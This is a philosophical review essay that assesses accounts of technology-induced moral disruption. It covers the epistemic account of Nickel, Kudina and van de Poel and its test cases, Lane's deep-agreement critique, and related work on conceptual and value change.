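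Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel also suggest that price affects who can seriously consider using a technology. *The feminist appropriation of pregnancy testing in 1970s Britain* (Olszynko-Gryn, 2017) offers some evidence for this. It reports that a home kit cost almost £2 in 1974, while a women's group in Cambridge charged 20p for a test. Such groups expected young women who dreaded being pregnant, but they also saw menopausal women and women who wanted a child. The Cambridge volunteers used the two minutes the test took to find out whether the woman wanted a child, so they would know whether mentioning abortion was relevant. The same result could raise a hard moral question for some women but not for others.

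This part of the account seems useful even to someone who doubts the rest, because it leads researchers to ask particular groups what they are deciding instead of asking whether "society" is confused. It does not show that everyone who faces a different situation is morally uncertain about it. Researchers still need evidence of that for each group.

Nickel and colleagues also claim that, in their cases, the record of uncertainty and inquiry begins well after the technology is developed and introduced to the public, up to several years later, and eventually ends even if the public controversy continues. The other two cases fit the delay reasonably well. Fisher described the lack of a language for comatose patients in 1955, a few years after the mechanical ventilator was developed in the early 1950s. The British Medical Journal letter about the pill that the paper cites dates from March 1962,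 about two years after the American approval.

The pregnancy test fits the account badly. Nickel and colleagues date its introduction to the late 1970s, but their evidence of medical opposition is a letter published in November 1976. The first home test on the US market, e.p.t, was not ready for sale until about a year later. According to NIH's *Thin Blue Line*, its manufacturer sought approval in 1976, had it ready by the end of 1977 and advertised it in women's magazines in 1978.

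In July 1976 the same journal printed another letter, Cunningham (1976), *California's position on pregnancy testing*, which reported that California had already passed legislation because of the dangers of do-it-yourself tests. Cunningham argued that the tests might be inaccurate, that the chemicals could hurt users or small children, and that users would still have to pay for confirmation and might lack access to proper care. According to NIH, however, several articles in the journal that year favoured home tests.

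Dating the introduction earlier doesn't save the claim, because opposition also began earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Could Women Be Trusted With Their Own Pregnancy Tests?* (2016) quotes a New York Times report that a mail-order firm tried to sell kits to American consumers in 1971, five years before the letter. The US Public Health Service opposed the firm at the time. In Britain, the Predictor home kit went on sale in 1971, and Olszynko-Gryn reports that by 1972 the Women's National Commission, an official umbrella body, was urging a ban on self-testing kits.

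A better defence is that none of this is moral uncertainty. Entwistle (1976), in *Do-it-yourself pregnancy tests*, wanted a law to restrict the kits to "those staff fully trained to use them", words that the 2022 quotation leaves out. Entwistle complained that untrained people changed the procedure and could not tell when a test had gone wrong. Cunningham's position was just as firm, so both letters look like controversy, which may start before inquiry does. But if Nickel and colleagues rely on this defence, they can no longer use Entwistle's letter as evidence of moral disruption among doctors.

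The timing claim also conflicts with their argument that the mere prospect of a quantum computer or a chip for selecting children's characteristics could be disruptive. They write that the "mere possibility" of the home test disrupted the medical community. If so, a delay after introduction cannot be a general feature of moral disruption, though it may be common when people have to use a technology before they discover what is difficult about it.

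The claim that uncertainty ends before controversy is harder to assess. Nickel and colleagues suggest that uncertainty ends either because groups answer the question for themselves or because politics displaces the inquiry. In the second case, individuals might remain as uncertain as before but stop leaving records of it. Nickel noted in 2020 that families may still find it hard to decide about life support, even though few people would condemn them for agreeing to withdraw it. For brain death, then, professional norms have become more settled while some private uncertainty remains.

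### A related model of value change

Van de Poel and Kudina give a more detailed version of Dewey's theory in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), published less than two weeks later. Their version begins with what Dewey calls an indeterminate situation, one that feels unsettling or incomplete although nobody can yet say what is wrong. The first step of inquiry is to turn this situation into a definite problem.

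The model distinguishes immediate valuing, an almost instinctive reaction, from generalized values, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. In the simplest example, Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants them all, but she also values justice. This tension leads her to inquire into what would be just, and she concludes that she should get three slices and Bob one, because she needs more. Van de Poel and Kudina add that she ought to ask Bob. Jane has reinterpreted justice for this situation. If many people reach similar judgments in other situations, the general value may shift from equal shares towards shares according to need.

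The same steps apply to Google Glass. Some people could not tell whether a wearer was recording them and called the device the end of privacy. This reaction was in tension with the idea of privacy as control over information. The inquiry that followed produced other interpretations of privacy, such as an expectation that strangers will leave one another alone in public.

Sometimes a value emerges that is not a version of an older one. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of sustainability, which grew out of many local worries about forests, pesticides and industry before people treated it as a general value. In all these cases, technology causes the change indirectly, by creating the situations that trigger inquiry.

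This model explains better than the 2022 paper how an uneasy reaction can lead to a changed value. But van de Poel and Kudina also write that value change may not require moral uncertainty. The tension between a reaction and a general value may be enough, and it can appear as controversy or as what Baker calls an anomaly, something that does not fit the established moral paradigm. This does not directly contradict the 2022 paper, since a value can change without disruption. But it leaves open what to call a change that comes through bitter controversy among people who are all sure of their views. Most people would call it disruptive, but Nickel and colleagues cannot call it that unless they find uncertainty somewhere in it.

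### Two objections

Nickel and colleagues consider the objection that their account focuses too much on knowledge, so it can explain changes in moral beliefs but not in behaviour or routines. They reply that disrupted routines always involve a moment of moral uncertainty, which may be unease rather than an explicit thought. Following Dewey, they hold that such unease leads people to evaluate what they had taken for granted. This answers the objection, because unease can change what people do before they have put it into words. But "always" goes beyond what three cases can support, and if any unease counts as uncertainty, it is hard to imagine a disruption without it.

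The other objection is that Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel neglect power. They answer that power struggles matter but are only part of the explanation and do not by themselves amount to disruption. People in different positions may be uncertain about different things, and a struggle over a technology is often also a struggle over how to understand it. This is plausible for brain death, where surgeons who wanted organs still had to persuade others that the donors were dead.

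Nickel and colleagues' example of a power struggle without disruption is the software that car makers used to evade emissions tests. It led to conflict and widespread indignation, but they say it did not make people morally uncertain and therefore "lacks the hallmarks of moral disruption". As it stands, the example only applies their definition. Someone who thinks disruption consists in conflict would call the same scandal disruptive.

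The example would support the account if there were a way to recognise disruption without first looking for uncertainty. One possible sign of disruption is a change in moral norms. People already believed that companies should not cheat on tests, and their indignation suggests that they went on believing it. By this measure the scandal was not disruptive, which is consistent with the account because there was no moral uncertainty. The support is modest because the example shows only that a technology can cause public anger without unsettling anybody's values, not that uncertainty unsettles them in other cases.

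Indignation is also weak evidence that nobody was uncertain. In 2020 Nickel suggested that people may escape uncertainty by clinging to old norms or rushing to adopt new ones, and that uncertainty therefore often appears in public as disagreement and controversy. Differential disruption is also a reason to ask whether the engineers who wrote the software were uncertain, as well as the public who read about it.

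A harder test would be a technology that changed a society's norms after a long fight in which hardly anybody was unsure. The Victorian campaign for women's lavatories may have been one. If both the campaigners and their opponents were sure of their views, Nickel and colleagues would have to conclude either that the campaign was not morally disruptive or that disruption can happen without uncertainty.

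## Is uncertainty a sign of disruption or of healthy moral debate?

The campaign for women's lavatories may have been disruptive even though hardly anybody was in doubt. Conversely, people may be full of doubt and argue fiercely while their moral life is working as it should. Benedict Lane, a philosopher at Delft, uses this possibility to criticise the 2022 paper in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* (2025). Lane calls the view of Nickel and colleagues the "epistemic account" because it explains disruption by what people do not know.

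Lane agrees that a change of routine is not enough for disruption. The refrigerator ended daily ice deliveries, but it didn't leave people unsure whether food in a fridge still needed ice. The ventilator, by contrast, left doctors unsure what their duty of care required. Lane finds the imaginary world of the pill hard to believe and suggests better ones, in which clean nuclear fusion replaces fossil fuels, or lab-grown meat replaces farm animals, without any moral ambiguity. Those changes would be momentous but not disruptive. Both sides therefore accept that disruptive change involves some uncertainty about how to interpret the situation, but they disagree about what kind of uncertainty it is.

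### Conflict as a sign of health

Lane compares disruption to illness and argues that a good account should distinguish a community whose moral inquiry is healthy, meaning that it can make progress, from one whose inquiry is in trouble. Lane's first objection is that the antagonism, personal stakes, risk and effort that Nickel and colleagues associate with disruption are all part of healthy inquiry.

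Lane draws support mostly from the philosophy of science. Imre Lakatos held that competition between rival views advances science, and that the sooner it starts, the better. Philip Kitcher argues that a community with several views is less likely to get stuck, and he extends this to morality: a good society encourages some members to consider alternatives even to its most established norms. Karl Popper saw a use for dogmatism, since a scientist who gives up a theory at the first difficulty never discovers its strengths. The moral philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people learn what is right partly by being blamed and held to account by those they have hurt. Someone with nothing at stake may reason irresponsibly about what happens to others.

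The objection is right that these features do not show disruption. A scientist who defends an unpopular theory for twenty years has a personal stake, takes a risk and spends a lot of effort, all within an ordinary scientific career. But the objection also assumes that disruption is unhealthy, which Nickel and colleagues never say. Lane admits that choosing one's own standards is a bit like marking one's own homework, and adds in a note that people may call this sort of conflict "healthy disruption" if they like. That concession makes much of the objection a dispute about the word "disruption". It is still fair to demand that a theory must identify which moral uncertainty is out of the ordinary, since moral uncertainty is common.

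Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel do not seem to have published a reply, but their texts contain parts of one. In 2020 Nickel had already allowed for virtuous uncertainty and contrasted moral disruption with the doubts of students in an introductory moral philosophy course. The students' doubts are presumably temporary and voluntary, and nobody thinks they do harm. In a disruption, people share the uncertainty and no longer know whom to trust or blame. Nickel and colleagues likewise write that uncertainty "undermines ordinary grounds for action". A student and a doctor may be unsure about the same patient, but only the doctor has lost the basis for a decision due tonight. This is a decent answer, although the 2022 paper does not use it to separate disruption from ordinary doubt.

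### Private doubts and a shared practice

Lane's second objection is that the epistemic account builds social disruption out of individual doubts. Nickel and colleagues write that moral uncertainty "starts as an individual phenomenon" and that a group is uncertain when its members are "individually or mutually uncertain". Lane takes this to mean that enough private doubts add up to a social one. In 2020, Nickel had instead written that the uncertainty "is itself a social phenomenon" and that people are in a condition of moral disruption together. Lane agrees with this earlier statement and thinks the later paper fails to capture it.

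There is some basis for a defence, since Nickel and colleagues use the word "mutually" and hold that inquiry succeeds only when the relevant group accepts the solution. Lane asks whether the group accepts it collectively or as individuals, and the answer is unclear from the 2022 paper.

Two imaginary hospitals show why the difference matters. In the first, every doctor is unsure whether a flat EEG means that a patient is dead. In the second, half the doctors are certain that it does and half are certain that it doesn't, so whether a patient is declared dead can depend on who is on shift. The second hospital has plainly lost something it needs, but because nobody there is uncertain, Nickel and colleagues would apparently have to call its trouble controversy instead of disruption. Something a little like this happened in the 1960s, when Guy Alexandre's criteria for death divided his colleagues.

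Nickel and colleagues could reply that the doctors would become uncertain as soon as they discussed their views with each other. Some probably would, but their doubts would then result from the hospital's lack of a common practice, whereas according to the account, the doubts must come first. This makes the second objection more damaging than the first.

### When deep agreement breaks down

Lane's alternative starts from the observation that people can disagree usefully only if they already agree about a great deal. Two doctors may dispute whether a man pulled from a river is dead, but both will feel for a pulse and accept what they find. Lane calls this background "deep agreement". It consists of shared ways of judging, including what counts as a reason and who counts as competent, and makes both agreement and disagreement possible. Social disruption, for Lane, feels like vertigo and is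 the breakdown of this deep agreement. If a machine keeps the pulse going, for example, the doctors may no longer agree on what would settle their dispute.

The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it means to follow a rule. Lane uses a well-known example from Saul Kripke, in which somebody who has never added numbers larger than 57 works out 57 + 68 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person may always have meant a slightly different rule, under which the answer is 5. All the earlier sums fit both rules. Looking for an instruction in the person's mind does not help, because the sceptic can interpret the instruction in two ways as well.

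Lane concludes that a rule does not determine in advance how it applies to new cases. 125 is correct because the community of people who add treats it as going on in the same way. Similarly, nothing in the earlier use of the word "dead" settled whether it covered a body with a beating heart and no working brain. People eventually agreed that it did, and from then on this counted as the right way to use the word. Lane thinks that no further evidence or argument could have settled the matter for a doctor working alone.

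This is a real alternative, but Lane exaggerates how much it differs from the 2022 paper. Nickel and colleagues also say that some problems need a new concept, and that people with different understandings of a word like "dead" "talk past one another". The idea of a missing clue is closer to Nickel's 2020 definition of uncertainty as a lack of sufficient reasons.

The ventilator case does not clearly support Lane either. Lane holds that disruptive technologies undermine the possibility of progress through inquiry, whereas on the epistemic account they trigger inquiry. But doctors kept inquiring about brain death for years, at a symposium and in a committee, and made progress. Lane calls this a breakdown that people could manage, but if they managed it by arguing with one another, inquiry was still possible. The way it ended is better evidence for Lane, because doctors soon accepted the Harvard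 criteria, so agreement in practice returned before there was any agreement on how to define death.

Lane wants to leave room for moral progress, and gives the change in attitudes to homosexuality as an example. But on this view, if a community eventually accepts a response to a disruption, that response counts as having been right all along, which Lane admits involves some moral luck. A critic can still appeal to standards that the community shares, but it is harder to see how a critic who thinks the whole community has settled on the wrong answer could be right.

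Lane's largest admission is that his account cannot explain how a technology brings about disruption, which a good account should do so that people can prepare for it. On Lane's account, technologies are only "occasions" for the breakdown of deep agreement, and nobody can anticipate it. Yet the 2022 paper set out to explain why some technologies are disruptive and others are not. Lane can say that agreement broke down in one case and held in the other, but not why.

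Lane may be conceding too much here. Earlier in the same article, Lane attributes the ventilator's disruptive power to its capacity to create ambiguous circumstances, which sounds a lot like a cause. Nothing guarantees agreement about the next new case, but a cause doesn't have to guarantee its effect. Ice causes accidents even though not every car skids on an icy road.

### The social media exception

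Nickel and colleagues close with an exception, suggesting that social media may disrupt morals by bypassing uncertainty and inquiry. They describe social media as dividing people into groups that talk among themselves and have their own values, norms and even facts. These groups clash over ideology but share no inquiry.

This conflicts with Nickel and colleagues' claim that disrupted routines always involve a moment of moral uncertainty. They could limit "always" to the kind of disruption in their three histories, since they allow that there may be other kinds. But they would then have to narrow their definition too, because it describes disruption as an attempt to close a gap in interpretation, and the members of these groups are not attempting to close one. Uncertainty would explain one kind of disruption, and something else would have to explain why both kinds count as disruption.

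The wording of the exception supports Lane's case, though Lane does not mention it. Nickel and colleagues say that social media may short-circuit "normal processes of moral uncertainty and inquiry". If those processes are normal, then uncertainty is part of a working moral life and disruption occurs when it fails, which is close to Lane's first objection. The groups have also lost the kind of conversation that the 2022 paper says inquiry requires, one in which consensus is still possible. Lane quotes that requirement and asks what makes consensus possible, and the answer is deep agreement.

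The fit is imperfect, because people in a confident online group may feel no vertigo. Lane could reply that people notice the loss of deep agreement only when it gets in the way of something they are trying to do together, such as settling a vaccination policy. Nickel and colleagues make a similar point about Google Glass. Björkholm (2025) gives the general idea some support in *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*. She argues that widespread disagreements about underlying commitments, which may arise over abortion or vaccination, can obstruct moral progress because the two sides fail to hold a rational conversation.

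Whether social media has divided people like this is an empirical question, and Nickel and colleagues offer no evidence on it. They propose the exception only on the condition that their interpretation is correct. As a point about their theory, the exception favours Lane, because it leaves room for the kind of disruption Lane describes.

### Concepts, certainties and disorientation

Lane also draws on the philosophers Marchiori and Scharp, who in 2024 defined conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal working of a concept, a cluster of concepts or a whole conceptual scheme. They argue against defining it by uncertainty. In the early 1990s astronomers were discussing planet-like objects around other stars, although planets by definition orbited the sun. Everybody agreed that these objects were not planets and needed a new word, so there was a conceptual gap but no uncertainty.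 In 2011 physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The result created a lot of uncertainty, but it was due to a badly attached fibre-optic cable, and no concept had stopped working.

Neither example refutes Nickel and colleagues, because the doubt about neutrinos was factual and the arrival of "exoplanet" looks more like a quiet change than a disruptive one. But Marchiori and Scharp offer a way to identify a disrupted concept without first looking for uncertain people, which the 2022 paper lacks. A historian could then check whether such disruptions usually make people morally uncertain. In *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, Halsband (2025) describes people becoming disoriented because a technology has disrupted concepts that used to guide them.

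Other writers explain moral change without starting from uncertainty. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) list six ways technology can change morality. It can add options, make an option easier or harder to choose, make new relationships possible, alter what people expect of each other, shift the balance of power, or change how people perceive a situation. The ventilator, for example, added an option that raised a new moral question. But a new option can also make a choice easier, as when a car lets somebody attend both a birthday party and a retirement party. So adding an option does not by itself explain why the ventilator was disruptive.

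Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, reply that Danaher and Sætra's list leaves out moral concepts. The ventilator made a new bodily state possible, but that state changed what doctors were permitted to do only once people understood it as "brain death". Similarly, the idea of reproductive autonomy shaped how people understood the choices that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) opened up after the first IVF birth in 1978. Hopster and colleagues call concepts "second-order mediators" because they channel the moral effects of the changes on the list.

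Hopster and colleagues distinguish a weak thesis, that moral change often passes through concepts, from a moderate one, that it always does, and a strong one, that it also requires the concepts themselves to change. They find the moderate thesis plausible but do not fully defend any of the three. They add that a familiar concept can slow change. People who reserve the term "moral agent" for human beings, for example, may see no reason to revise their morals when they meet an intelligent robot. Some change may therefore be quiet because an old concept already covers the new case. The strong thesis would be less useful here, because if every moral change altered a concept, conceptual change could not distinguish the disruptive cases from the rest.

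Hermann (2023), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Moral Certainty*, distinguishes ordinary doubts from disruptive ones. Hermann also starts from Wittgenstein. Morally competent people treat some things as certain, such as the wrongness of hurting someone for no reason, and hold these certainties fixed, like an axis, while they doubt other things. Some certainties belong to a particular practice. A carer in a home for the elderly takes for granted that residents deserve respect and that carers must attend to their needs. A carer who cannot decide which resident to help first has an ordinary doubt. If robots lift the residents and keep them company, carers may begin to doubt what good care is and who is responsible for it. These doubts are disruptive because they extend to the certainties themselves.

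Nickel and colleagues could use this distinction to answer Lane's first objection without accepting his view of rules. But Hermann writes mostly about how robots could affect care, so the example is not evidence that carers have lost any certainty.

Joel Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, come closest to settling the dispute. They argue that disruptive technologies challenge people's capacity to orient themselves by norms and to coordinate joint action. This definition can cover both imaginary hospitals, since the doctors in the first have lost their orientation, while those in the second are each sure of themselves but cannot coordinate. Anderson and colleagues also hold that disruption is a burden, and to that extent bad, but may still contribute to moral progress, so a debate can be both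 disruptive and valuable.

Anderson and colleagues also point out that the resources for coping with disruption may be unequally distributed, which extends the idea of differential disruption. Two people may face the same moral question while only one of them has the time, education or conversation partners to work out an answer.

It is hard to choose between these accounts on the evidence so far, partly because so many of them rely on the example of the ventilator. In that case, doctors were uncertain, a concept was missing and a shared practice was in trouble at the same time. Every account can describe the case, so we can't tell from it which of the three made the change disruptive. The participants in the debate are also fairly closely connected. A Dutch research programme on socially disruptive technologies supported the 2022 paper, and Lane thanks the audience at the programme's 2024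 conference for comments on a draft.

### Citing the account and testing it

Hopster and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as a source on brain death. They do not check whether anyone was uncertain, and their argument does not require this check.

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, extends the paper to swarms of drones that work with human operators in disasters. He cites it to challenge the assumption that designers can simply identify a fixed set of values and build them into a machine. For example, because drones do not get tired, institutions may come to expect continuous preparedness and value it more. This is a sensible use of the general idea of technomoral change.

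But Longo also blurs the paper's main distinction. He lists three ways value change can be disruptive, one of which is settling into new routines without much public debate. Nickel and colleagues allow for disruption with little public controversy, but only if someone is morally uncertain. Longo's report is a narrative literature review, and he does not investigate whether operators or disaster victims were morally uncertain, so he applies the account without testing it.

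A system in Longo's review that uses drones to sort casualties by urgency would make a good test. It has a "violet" category for people whom it would be unethical to classify as dead from a distance. As with brain death, people have had to add a category because "alive" and "dead" were not enough. A researcher could ask rescuers what they think they owe to a person marked violet, whether they were unsure about this before the category existed, and whether they now agree with one another.
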